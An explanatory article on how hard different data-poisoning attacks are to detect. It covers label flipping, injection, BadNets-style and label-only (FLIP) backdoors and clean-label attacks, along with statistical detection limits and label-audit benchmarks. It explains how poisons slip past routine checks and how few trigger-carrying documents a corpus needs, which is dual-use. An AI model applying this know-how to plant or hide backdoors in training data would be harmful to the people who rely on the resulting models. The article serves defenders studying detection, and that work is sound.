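# How hard data poisoning is to detect: label, injection, backdoor and clean-label attacks compared

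## Four kinds of data poisoning and the checks they must pass

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data on which a machine-learning model trains. An attacker can alter or add some of the training data without touching the finished model. Ordinary training then carries the damage into the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned classifiers of images, text, audio and malware. Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory. In one, attackers fed similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools judgements on suspicious files, so that it would misclassify the family. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum,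 Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of practitioners in which organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

Most of the research concerns supervised learning, where each training example (x, y) pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, the answer the model should learn to give. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 50,000 photographs from the web, 5,000 for each of ten classes, including cats, dogs and frogs. An attacker is responsible for 500 of the 50,000. Each of those 500 is a poisoned example, or poison, and the poison rate (the share of the training set that is poisoned) is 1%.

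Practitioner guides commonly sort data poisoning attacks into four kinds. For example, IBM's *What is data poisoning?*, by Krantz and Jonker, lists label flipping, data injection, backdoor attacks and clean-label attacks.

In label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels in the training data but leaves the images unchanged, for example by labeling 500 photos of cats as "dog". The attacker may want to make the classifier less accurate overall, which can require poisoning a large share of the data, or to make it confuse two particular classes.

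Injection adds new records to the training set. For example, the attacker fabricates 500 photographs, labels them and leaves them where the company's scraper will collect them. The labels may be right or wrong.

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the model. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. Here, the attacker would put the patch in a corner of 500 images of cats, dogs and so on, and label them all "frog". The classifier learns to call anything with the patch a frog, but treats ordinary photographs as before. The patch is the trigger, and the attacker has to add it to the input again when the model is in use. Goldblum and colleagues' main distinction is between backdoor attacks, which need this later access to the input, and triggerless attacks, which need access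 only to the training data.

Clean-label poisoning keeps every label correct. The attacker takes 500 images of frogs, labelled "frog", and alters their pixels slightly. One well-studied version uses feature space, where a neural network represents each input as a vector and similar inputs lie close together. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attacker tries to move the altered frog close, in feature space, to a particular photograph the attacker wants misread, such as one of a certain dog, while keeping its pixels close to those of the original frog. The label stays clean because a person looking at the picture still sees a frog. An attack is dirty-label if a careful person would call the labels on its poisons wrong.

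### Where the categories overlap

The four names describe different aspects of an attack, so a single attack can fit more than one. "Injection" refers to how the data got in, "backdoor" to what the attacker wants from the model, and "clean-label" to the fact that the attacker left the labels correct. For example, if an attacker uploads 500 new, correctly labelled photographs of frogs, each with a faint pattern that will later serve as a trigger, the attack is injection, a backdoor and clean-label poisoning all at once.

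The guides apply these categories inconsistently. Krantz and Jonker list Nightshade under label flipping, but they describe it as a tool artists use to alter the pixels of their images before putting them online, which doesn't require changing any labels. Their common example of data injection is SQL injection, an attack on a database query that has nothing to do with training. Oracle's *What Is AI Poisoning?* has the same four types but describes injected data as carrying incorrect labels, which would make all injection dirty-label. Built In's *What Is Data Poisoning?* includes a class of "gradient-based" attacks, named after the mathematics the attacker uses.

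Academic surveys do only somewhat better. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, divides attacks into three classes: label flipping, watermarking (merging a target image into training images) and clean-label. Qiu classifies the feature-space attack of Shafahi and colleagues as watermarking, whereas both Vassilev and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues treat it as clean-label. Qiu also counts as label flipping an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker sends emails that end up labelled "spam" but contain many ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. But those labels are correct, because an unwanted email padded with ordinary words is still spam.

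*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks into three classes by what the attacker changes: only the label, only the input, or both. Ordinary backdoors such as BadNets change both, while clean-label backdoors change only the input. Injecting a whole new record needs a fourth class, because the attacker adds data rather than changing an existing record.

The field's reference taxonomy is report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is dated March 2025. AI 100-2 sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal and then by what the attacker controls. An availability attack makes the model worse overall. An integrity attack causes errors where the attacker wants them, either on a few chosen inputs (targeted poisoning) or on any input with the trigger (backdoor poisoning). "Training data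 control" covers both inserting and modifying examples, so injection is not a separate class. "Label limit" means that the attacker cannot set the labels, and clean-label poisoning is any poisoning done under that limit. It therefore appears under both availability and integrity, with a separate entry for clean-label backdoors.

| What the attacker changes | In the running case | Usual name | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
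|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 500 cats relabelled "dog" | Label poisoning | Availability or targeted poisoning |
| Input only | 500 frogs with altered pixels, still labelled "frog" | Clean-label poisoning | Clean-label poisoning; clean-label backdoor if there is a trigger |
| Label and input | 500 photographs with a patch, relabelled "frog" | Backdoor poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
| A whole new record | 500 fabricated photographs with labels | Injection | No class of its own; the attacker's goal decides |

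Even NIST's categories have slightly unclear boundaries. The body of the report defines label flipping as generating training examples with incorrect or altered labels, which would include a fabricated photograph with a wrong label. The glossary excludes that photograph because it allows the attacker to change only labels. "Clean-label" also has two senses. Vassilev and colleagues define it by the attacker's control over labels. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the survey whose framework inspired NIST's treatment of poisoning, adds that the changes are imperceptible and preserve the input's meaning. The two senses usually coincide, but they can differ when, say, antivirus software assigns the labels and gets one wrong, so that the label is incorrect even though the attacker had no control over it. For questions of detection, the better test is whether a careful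 person would call the label right, whoever assigned it, because a reviewer can check that.

### The checks between a poison and the finished model

A dataset and the model trained on it usually pass through several checks meant to catch broken files and careless labelling. These checks also catch some poisoned data, although they were not designed to detect attacks.

First, a script checks that every file opens as an image of the right size and that every label is one of the ten permitted. A picture of a cat labeled "dog" passes because "dog" is a permitted label, so any of the four kinds of poisoning passes if the attacker follows the format.

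The next check covers summary statistics, such as images per class, average brightness and number of duplicates. Relabelling 500 cats as dogs leaves 4,500 cats and 5,500 dogs, which is noticeable in a set that should be balanced, but nobody knows what the counts should be in a set scraped from the web. The patched photographs likewise increase the frog class by 500. Altering frog photographs without changing their labels leaves every count unchanged, and pixel changes too faint to see will hardly move an average over 50,000 images.

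A label audit checks examples one by one. Typically, a program trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and lists the examples whose given labels differ from the predictions. Cats labelled "dog" tend to appear on that list. Patched cats labelled "frog" may not, because a model trained on other patched images has learned to associate the patch with "frog" and will predict the false label. A clean-label poison is correctly labelled, but it could still be listed if its altered features make the model predict "dog".

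People tend to trust human review more than any other check, but it is slow. At two seconds per image, reviewing 50,000 photographs takes about 28 hours without a break, so a company is likely to review only a sample. A random sample of 500 will contain about five of the attacker's poisons. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good, though far from perfect, at spotting poisons with changed labels, but performed close to chance when only the input had changed. They conclude that human supervision does not deserve its reputation as the last line of defence.

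The last check, made after training, is held-out accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test data kept out of training. Availability attacks usually fail it because they aim to cause a large drop in accuracy, but by then the company has already paid for the training. Targeted and backdoor attacks mostly pass. If the attacker wants one particular photograph of a dog misread, and it happens to be among 10,000 test images, the error lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. A backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on test images without the trigger. Cinà and colleagues describe high accuracy as something the backdoor attacker needs, because a malicious contractor who trains a model for a client has to deliver one that passes the client's validation. Applying the accuracy check to single training examples has the same weakness. A filter known as RONI discards any example that lowers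 accuracy when added, but Qiu points out that attacks on one specific instance are hard to detect this way because they do so little damage elsewhere.

### The common ranking

Many people conclude from these checks that label poisoning is the easiest to detect, backdoors are harder and clean-label attacks are the hardest. Krantz and Jonker count clean-label attacks "among the stealthiest", and Mindgard, a security vendor, explains that they don't trigger automatic label checks. A teaching table in Lilly Tech Systems' *Data Poisoning Attacks* rates label flipping as moderately difficult to detect, because an audit of the data can find it, and backdoors as hard, because the model passes standard evaluation. Oracle calls clean-label and backdoor attacks "more sophisticated" than flipping and injection, a claim more about the skill involved than about detection. Qiu is the most explicit, saying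 that human or automated supervision can easily detect label flips and watermarks, while clean-label attacks are very difficult to detect.

Injection has no settled place in this order, which is unsurprising for a category that says nothing about what the new records look like.

The reasoning behind the ranking holds for routine checks, since a poison with a correct label does get past a check for incorrect labels. But a defender who suspects poisoning can run detectors built for the purpose, which examine other things, such as a network's internal representations. In Vassilev and colleagues' account, difficulty depends mainly on the attacker's goal and the poison rate, and much less on the label. They describe availability attacks as usually detectable from standard performance metrics and targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against, and they report that methods that clean the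 training data do better against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it. Zeng and colleagues' results are also hard to fit into a single ranking, because most of the automated methods they tried did better than the human experts on attacks that change only the input.

### How to measure detection

A detector usually scores every training example for suspiciousness and flags those above a threshold. Recall, which Zeng and colleagues call the poison filtering rate, is the share of poisoned examples it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either number means little alone, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

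Researchers often summarise the trade-off with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, that is how often the model labels photographs of other things "frog" when the patch is added. A detector with high recall can still barely lower the attack success rate if the few poisons it misses are enough to plant the backdoor.

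None of these figures tells the company how many of the flagged photographs are actually poisoned. That depends on the poison rate. Suppose that a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, which sounds good. Of the 500 poisons it flags 450. Of the 49,500 clean photographs it flags 5%, or 2,475. The company now has 2,925 flagged photographs, of which about 15% are poisoned. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and poison rate p, the poisoned share of the flagged items is

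rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. With 50 poisons instead of 500, the same detector finds 45 of them but also raises roughly 2,500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the original 500, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. The AUROC doesn't reflect these differences because it doesn't depend on the poison rate. If the detector outputs only "flag" or "no flag", its AUROC (counting ties as half) is 0.925 with either 500 or 50 poisons.

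How much the false alarms matter depends on what the company does with the flagged photographs. If it discards them all, it loses 5% of the clean photographs and still leaves 50 poisons in the data. That loss may barely affect a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs, though detectors that look for unusual images tend to remove rare but legitimate ones first. If the company instead sends all 2,925 to a reviewer, checking them at two seconds each takes less than two hours and works well enough against relabelled cats. With clean-label poisons, the reviewer would have little basis for picking out the 450 poisoned frogs, because they look as normal as the other 2,475 photographs.

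## How much evidence each kind of attack leaves

A poisoned frog image that looks normal to a reviewer may still differ from clean frog images in ways that a program can measure. Statisticians have long studied how to detect a faint signal in a few out of many noisy measurements, and their results show limits on what any detector can do.

We can treat each clean example (x, y) as a random draw from a probability distribution P, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of photograph and label. Poisoned examples come from a different distribution, Q. A detector has to decide whether a given example came from P or Q. If P and Q were identical, no detector could do better than guessing.

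### Which part of the distribution each attack disturbs

The probability of a pair is the product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

Here p(x) is the probability that photograph x appears in the data, and p(y | x) is the probability that photograph x has label y. In clean data, p(y | x) is close to 1 for the correct label, because a photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" apart from the occasional mistake.

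Label poisoning changes only p(y | x). The 500 cats relabelled "dog" were already in the dataset, so the distribution of images stays the same. But cats are very rarely labelled "dog" under P. If ordinary labelling mistakes would put "dog" on five of the 5,000 cats, the attacker has raised that number about a hundredfold. This is strong evidence, but only a detector that can recognise a cat can use it, because neither the photograph nor the label is odd by itself.

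Injection often disturbs p(x), because the attacker makes the fabricated photographs by a separate process. They may share a style or resolution, or be near-copies of a few originals. A careful attacker leaves less evidence. Adding 500 genuine, correctly labelled photographs of frogs changes little except the balance of classes, though false labels would also disturb p(y | x).

A dirty-label backdoor disturbs both factors, since its patched images would hardly ever occur in clean data and have the wrong labels. It also leaves evidence that is visible only across examples, because the same patch appears in all 500 images, always with the label "frog".

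Clean-label poisoning does not change p(y | x) and changes p(x) only slightly. For example, an altered photograph of a frog is slightly unusual but still has the correct label. Clean-label poisons therefore seem to leave the least evidence when measured in pixels and labels, which is the intuition behind the common ranking.

### Evidence in a single example

Total variation distance, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The examples that a detector flags form one such set. So a detector that flags a share a of clean examples can flag at most

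a + TV(P, Q)

of the poisoned ones. Statisticians call this second share the power of the test; it is the recall the detector can expect. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, state the same limit in terms of errors: the false positive rate and the miss rate of the best possible test add up to 1 − TV(P, Q).

The best test flags an example if its probability under Q, divided by its probability under P, exceeds a threshold. No other test with the same false positive rate has more power. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Mao (2022) proves in *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes.

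Suppose a detector reduces each photograph to one score. Clean scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poison scores follow the same curve shifted upwards. The best test flags every score above a cut-off, and a cut-off of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. This test catches 95% of the poisons if the attack shifts their scores by 4 standard deviations, but only about 3% if the shift is 0.5.

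In the running case the company has 49,500 clean photographs, so it gets 495 false alarms whether the shift is large or small. With the large shift it also flags about 477 of the 500 poisoned photographs, so roughly half of its flags are correct. With the small shift it flags 17 of the 500.

The total variation distances are 0.95 and 0.20, so the upper bounds on recall are 96% for the large shift and 21% for the small one. Actual recall is close to the bound for the large shift but far below it for the small one. AUROC is also a poor guide here. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector misses 97% of the poisons under the small shift, even though its AUROC of 0.64 suggests it is weak but usable.

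### Evidence across the whole dataset

A defender can also test whether a dataset as a whole is contaminated, without identifying the poisoned examples. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (2020) describes a check that compares incoming data with trusted data and discards the whole batch if the two don't seem to share a distribution.

Testing all the examples together can detect poisoning that tests on single examples miss. If the attacker poisons 2,500 of the 50,000 photographs, with the same small shift of 0.5, the average score rises by 0.025. The average typically varies by about 0.0045 by chance, so the rise is more than five times the noise. At a 1% false positive rate, a test on the average would detect the contamination almost every time. A test on single photographs would still catch only 3% of the poisons, so the company would know that someone had poisoned its data but have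 little idea which photographs to remove.

With the original 500 poisons, the average rises by 0.005, about the size of the noise, and the same test succeeds only 11% of the time. Cutting the number of poisons to a fifth cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to a fifth and its square to a twenty-fifth.

The general limit has the same form. Let n be the number of examples and e the poison rate, so that the contaminated data come from the mixture (1 − e)P + eQ. Let χ²(Q, P) be the average over clean data of (q/p − 1)², where q and p are the probabilities of an example under Q and P. It measures how much more common some examples are among the poisons than among clean data. Cai and Wu show that, as n grows, no test can see the contamination if the squared Hellinger distance between P and the mixture (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) is far below 1/n. That distance is never more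 than e²·χ²(Q, P). So nobody can see the contamination when

n · e² · χ²(Q, P)

is well below 1. At 0.01, for instance, the best test's two error rates still add up to about 0.95 at the least, and guessing gives 1.

A value far above 1 doesn't guarantee detection, because a few very rare outcomes can make χ² enormous. For example, a single poison with a shift of 4 among 50,000 photographs gives a value of about 178. But one or two clean photographs will also score above 4 by chance, so the poison doesn't stand out.

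For 500 poisons in 50,000 examples, n·e² is 5, so no test can detect the contamination if χ² is well below 0.2. A shift of 0.5 has a χ² of 0.28, which makes n·e²·χ² about 1.4. This is consistent with the average-score test succeeding only occasionally.

In a text corpus of 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, n·e² is only about 0.0006. If the poisoned documents were somewhat unusual, with a χ² of 1 or even 10, no test on the whole corpus could reveal them. But suppose that every poisoned document contains a trigger phrase, that the defender knows the phrase, and that one clean document in a million contains it too. When a feature is present in every poisoned document and in a share r of clean ones, its χ² is (1 − r)/r. In this example χ² is about a million, so n·e²·χ² is about 625.

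Counting the documents that contain the phrase gives the same answer. The defender expects about 100 clean documents, give or take 10, and finds 350 in total. The excess is 25 times the usual fluctuation, and 25² is 625. Someone can read all 350 in a few days, and 250 of them are poisoned. A tiny poison rate therefore doesn't protect an attacker whose trigger the defender knows.

### What it costs not to know the trigger

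Usually the defender doesn't know it. That ignorance has several parts, and they are not equally expensive.

A defender with the right score can detect poisons almost as well without knowing how many there are or how strong they are. Cai and Wu analyse a test called higher criticism, which compares the number of scores beyond each possible cut-off with the number expected in clean data, and looks for the largest excess relative to chance. In the Gaussian case and many others, in the limit of large samples, it can detect anything the best test can, without knowing the poison rate or the size of the shift. As a rough guide, their formula implies that detecting 50 poisons among 50,000 photographs requires a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, and detecting five requires about 2.9. With so few poisons, the average score is useless, and the evidence is a slight surplus of extreme scores.

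A defender who doesn't know which feature to look at needs more evidence, because they must test many candidates and each test is another chance of a false alarm. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted false positive rate by the number of candidates. In a proof for likelihood-ratio tests, Mao similarly bounds false alarms by multiplying the bound for one alternative by the number of alternatives. Because the chance of a false alarm falls exponentially as evidence accumulates, the extra evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

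If the defender knows the phrase and it occurs in about 100 clean documents, roughly 25 extra documents are enough to raise an alarm with a 1% chance of being false. If the defender has to consider every five-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is about 3 × 10²³ candidates, it takes roughly 130 extra documents, so the 250 poisoned documents would still stand out.

That calculation overestimates the defender's chance of detecting an attack, because it assumes the defender knows how often every phrase appears in clean data. Phrases can also surge without an attack, such as after a news event or when many websites copy the same template. The calculation also assumes that the trigger is on the list, but a writing style or a faint pattern in an image would not be.

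A poisoned image can be much easier to detect if the defender knows what pattern the attacker added. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose, unrealistically, that these numbers vary independently in clean images, and that the attacker's pattern shifts each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation. A defender who knows the pattern can add up the small shifts in the pattern's direction to get a total shift of 5.5 standard deviations, which is enough to detect 99.9% of the poisoned images at a 1% false positive rate. A defender who doesn't know the pattern might instead measure each image's overall distance from the average, which detects about 3% at the same false positive rate.

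Poisons are somewhat easier to detect if many of them share the same pattern. Among 50,000 images, a test for any shift in the average image would detect 500 such poisons about a third of the time and 1,000 almost always. If each poison had its own random pattern, the changes would cancel out and the test would not detect them.

If the defender can't restrict the candidates at all, there is no general solution. A detector that knows both P and Q can use the Neyman–Pearson test. But Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that if the set of possible examples is infinite, a detector that knows P exactly but not Q does no better than guessing for some pair of clean and poison distributions. This holds even among pairs that overlap very little.

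For example, if clean images are spread evenly over a vast set and the attacker draws poisons from a secret 1% of it, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.99. Anyone who knew which 1% the attacker used would catch almost every poison. Anyone else would notice nothing wrong until images started to repeat. For a finite set, the number of examples that Pichler and colleagues require grows roughly with the square root of the size of the set. For 32-by-32 colour images, that number has about 3,700 digits.

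Pichler and colleagues add that detection can still work in specific scenarios. Their theorem also allows the attacker to use a secret set from which a model couldn't learn anything, a freedom that real attackers don't have.

### Knowing what clean data look like

All the calculations so far assume that P is known. In practice a defender estimates it, often from a base set, a small collection of examples assumed to be clean. The 2,500 poisons in the earlier example moved the average score by 0.025. If the company has only 1,000 clean photographs for comparison, its estimate of the clean average is uncertain by about 0.032, more than the shift, so it can no longer detect the poisoning with near certainty.

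*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a more general result. Suppose U and V are two plausible distributions of clean data that give some photograph different correct labels. An attacker can turn a dataset of n examples drawn from U into one that has exactly the distribution of V by changing, on average, TV(U, V) · n examples, where TV is the total variation distance. If that distance is 1%, an average of 500 changes in 50,000 examples is enough. Nothing in the poisoned dataset distinguishes it from a clean dataset drawn from V, so the defender needs outside knowledge that U is the true distribution. The paper also shows that telling U from V takes at least on the order of 1/TV(U, V) clean examples, or about 100 in this case.

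### When a faint trace is still detectable

Weak traces make clean-label attacks hard to detect for a fixed detector that reads fixed features, which is the reasoning behind the common ranking. If the poisons move the detector's score by only half a standard deviation, it will miss 97% of them at a 1% false positive rate, and no choice of threshold will catch more at that rate. But a different score computed from the same photographs may separate the poisons much better.

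In the image example above, a change of a tenth of a standard deviation per number would be hard for a person to see, but the whole image contained enough evidence for near-perfect detection. A neural network can't create such evidence, because nothing it computes from the pixels can make P and Q further apart than they were in the pixels. But it can combine small amounts of evidence from thousands of pixels so that a simple test can find it.

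The split between p(x) and p(y | x) also depends on the features used. In a feature collision attack, for example, the attacker alters an image of a frog so that it lies next to a particular dog in feature space. Measured by those features, the image sits among dogs but has the label "frog", so it looks much like an example with a flipped label.

There is also reason to expect some trace from any attack that works. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a handful of poisons must jointly influence training strongly enough to change what the model does, whereas an attacker can often hide an odd-looking feature without weakening the attack. This matters most when the defender doesn't know the trigger. If a backdoor works, ordinary training has already found the trigger pattern, so the defender can look for it in the trained network instead of searching through possible pixel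 patterns.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that a poisoned item can't be exchangeable with clean data, meaning that swapping it with clean items changes the joint probabilities. The proof doesn't rule out a poison that, considered alone, has the same distribution as a clean example. A detector that scores examples one at a time would find no evidence of such a poison, because all of the evidence would lie in its relation to the rest of the data. The paper's practical test needs some clean data, but the minimum amount is an open question.

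A triggerless attack on one photograph of a dog only has to change a single prediction, so a few poisons that barely affect the rest of the model may be enough. A backdoor's poisons must teach the model a general rule, because the backdoor has to work on any photograph with the patch.

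## Label poisoning

The only evidence of label poisoning is the mismatch between photographs and their labels, and its strength depends on which labels the attacker changes.

The simplest method is to pick photographs at random and give each one a random wrong label. If the attacker does this to 20% of a dataset with ten classes, about 80 of every 100 cat photographs still have the label "cat", and each of the other nine labels is on only about two. A classifier can still learn what a cat looks like from these photographs, so the attacker has to change many labels to ruin the model.

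In a targeted attack, every flipped label is wrong in the same way, as when the attacker relabels 500 cats as "dog". The wrong labels reinforce one another, so the attacker needs fewer of them than with random flips to make the model mistake cats for dogs, and accuracy on the other eight classes barely drops.

To optimise label flips, the attacker uses a program to find the labels whose change does most for a chosen goal. This can make an attack far more effective than flipping labels at random. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) attacked CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, by changing only labels. They wanted the trained model to misclassify photographs of one class whenever they contained a faint wave pattern. The attack success rate was 23% when they flipped 1,500 labels picked at random from that class and 99.8% when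 they flipped 1,500 optimised labels.

The photographs pass every check on the inputs whichever labels the attacker picks, because they still match the original files byte for byte. Class counts can shift, but an attacker can avoid that by relabelling 250 cats as dogs and 250 dogs as cats. The defender has to judge whether each label fits its photograph, and many labels that no attacker has changed don't fit either.

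### Honest mistakes as cover

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any class. They blame much of this on minimally trained crowd workers and on a design that allows only one label per image. That label often reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph rather than the most prominent object in it. Some errors are very hard to see. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was actually a sidewinder, and the two look nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

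Even estimates of the error rate differ. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports 11.1% from the new annotations and 15.7% from an older relabelling, and the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. CIFAR-10 is much cleaner, with only 0.8% of test images having a label that differs from the most common human vote.

Suppose the company in the running case had a perfect audit that listed every wrong label and nothing else. At ImageNet's error rate, the list would include about 5,500 honest mistakes from the 49,500 photographs the attacker didn't touch, and the attacker's 500 flipped labels would make up 8% of it. At CIFAR-10's rate, there would be about 400 honest mistakes, and the flipped labels would make up more than half of the list.

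If the company only wants a good model, it can correct or delete everything on the list, whoever is to blame. But a long list is very weak evidence of an attack. When many classifiers all disagree with a label, it's reasonable to distrust the label, but that isn't a reason to suspect an attacker. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found 1,892 that every one of them got wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects.

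### How the label audits work

Label audits differ mainly in what they compare a label with.

Neighbour disagreement compares a photograph's label with the labels of similar photographs. The score is the share of the k closest other photographs in feature space that have a different label. A common cut-off is 0.5, which flags a photograph if most of these neighbours have a different label.

For example, an attacker might relabel a photograph of a cat as "dog". Of its 20 nearest neighbours (k = 20), 16 are labelled "cat", three "dog" and one "frog". Seventeen of the 20 have a label other than "dog", so the score is 17/20 = 0.85 and the program flags the photograph. With its true label, it would have scored 4/20 = 0.2 and passed.

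Suppose another cat resembles a small dog and has 11 neighbours labelled "dog" and nine labelled "cat". Relabelled "dog", it scores 9/20 = 0.45 and passes the audit, whereas with its correct label it would score 0.55 and be flagged. Flipped labels can also make each other harder to detect. If the attacker relabels eight of the first cat's 16 "cat" neighbours as "dog" as well, only nine of its 20 neighbours still have a label other than "dog", and its score falls from 0.85 to 0.45.

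A prototype audit averages the vectors of the photographs under each label, then measures how similar each photograph is to each average. A photograph's score is its highest similarity to any class minus its similarity to the class on its label. The score is zero if the labelled class is the best match. A cat photograph relabelled "dog", with a similarity of 0.60 to the cat average and 0.45 to the dog average, scores 0.15. Flipped labels contaminate the averages, so a more careful version drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recomputes the average.

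Like a basic label audit, confident learning compares each example's label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that example, but it sets a separate threshold for each class. If photographs labelled "cat" get an average probability of 0.8 for "cat", the threshold for that class is 0.8. A photograph labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.9 for "cat" therefore counts as a probable cat. The program counts such cases for every pair of classes to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong. One version then flags that many photographs in the class, starting with those whose labels have the lowest predicted probability.

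The audit that needs the least compute checks each example's training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the assigned label. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.02 gives 3.9. A network tends to learn the patterns that many examples share before it memorises individual wrong labels, so a flipped label that has a high loss early in training may have a low one by the end. Averaging the loss over the whole of training reduces this problem.

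Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many variants of the loss and confident-learning audits. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, and they measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Their best all-round method averages the model's probabilities over training and measures how far the probability of the most likely other class exceeds that of the assigned class. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, it missed 7.2% of the flipped labels.

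Random flips are an easier test, though. When all the mislabelled examples from each class were given the same wrong label, as in a targeted attack, the version of confident learning described above missed 33% of them, against 9% for random flips. The averaged method did well on both kinds of flip in CIFAR-10, but in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it missed 17.7% of targeted flips, against 9.5% of random ones. On real human errors in CIFAR-10 images, with 9% of labels wrong, it missed 23.4%. That isn't directly comparable with the 7.2%, because a lower error rate also leaves fewer errors to find among more correct labels. On a noisier set of human labels, with 40% wrong, the same method missed only 12.6%. But Pickler and colleagues suggest that real mistakes tend to confuse a few related classes, so they resemble targeted flips more than random ones.

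### A backdoor made only of labels

Flipped labels are still generally easy to detect, since even the weaker figures mean that an audit finds most of them. FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues, is much harder to detect.

The attacker first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using photographs that contain the trigger, and records how its parameters change. A program then searches for labels that would change a model's parameters in the same direction when it trains on the original photographs. The attacker flips the labels for which the search results most strongly favor a wrong class. The victim's training set contains no copies of the trigger, but a model trained on it still responds to the trigger.

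In the main example, the attacker wants trucks with the wave pattern to be classified as "deer". Flipping 1,500 labels, or 3% of the training set, achieves this for 99.8% of test trucks and lowers held-out accuracy from 92.4% to 89.9%. With 1,000 flips, the attack still succeeds 99.4% of the time. Jha and colleagues have crowd-sourced labelling in mind, where a company collects its own photographs but pays anonymous workers to label them. If some of those workers collude, the company's full control of the images doesn't protect it.

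The attack is less effective under some conditions. A trigger of three altered pixels works only 30% of the time. The wave pattern's success rate falls to 22% if the attacker knows only a fifth of the training photographs, and is about 40% against a large pre-trained model whose final layer the victim retrains.

Label poisoning can also visibly change the class counts. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on photographs of trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, so the poisoned set must contain at least 6,000 labelled "deer" and fewer than 4,000 labelled "truck". Anyone who knew the set should be balanced would notice, but a company with a scraped dataset would not.

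### The same audit on different features

To find out why label audits struggle with FLIP, Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour test (k = 20) on the same poisoned labels and changed only the network that supplied the features. In this case, the attacker wanted dogs with the trigger to be classified as "cat".

The test had an AUROC of 0.546, hardly better than guessing, when it used features from the model trained on the poisoned labels. Its AUROC rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained on unlabeled photographs. Dey and Islam kept DINOv2 frozen, so the suspect labels could not affect it.

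The poisoned model's architecture does not explain why its features did worse than DINOv2's on the neighbour test. A network with the same architecture, trained on the correct labels, produced features that scored 0.995. No defender could use that network, because anyone with the correct labels wouldn't need an audit. Training on false labels had moved the dogs mislabelled as cats in among the cats, so their labels matched their neighbours'.

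The training-loss audit has the same problem, since it relies on the model that learned the false labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.757 on dog-to-cat flips. To catch 90% of those flips, a defender would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled photographs, more than half the dataset, compared with 2,082 using the prototype audit on DINOv2 features.

Dey and Islam also deleted the flagged photographs and retrained the victim's model, since the purpose of detection is to get a better model. They compared the prototype audit with SPECTRE, a backdoor defence that searches each class for an unusual pattern in the poisoned model's features. SPECTRE was the obvious comparison because Jha and colleagues had found that it cut FLIP's success rate to 1.7%, while two older defences left it at 79% and 86%.

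| Attack | Defence | Photographs deleted | Held-out accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit on DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
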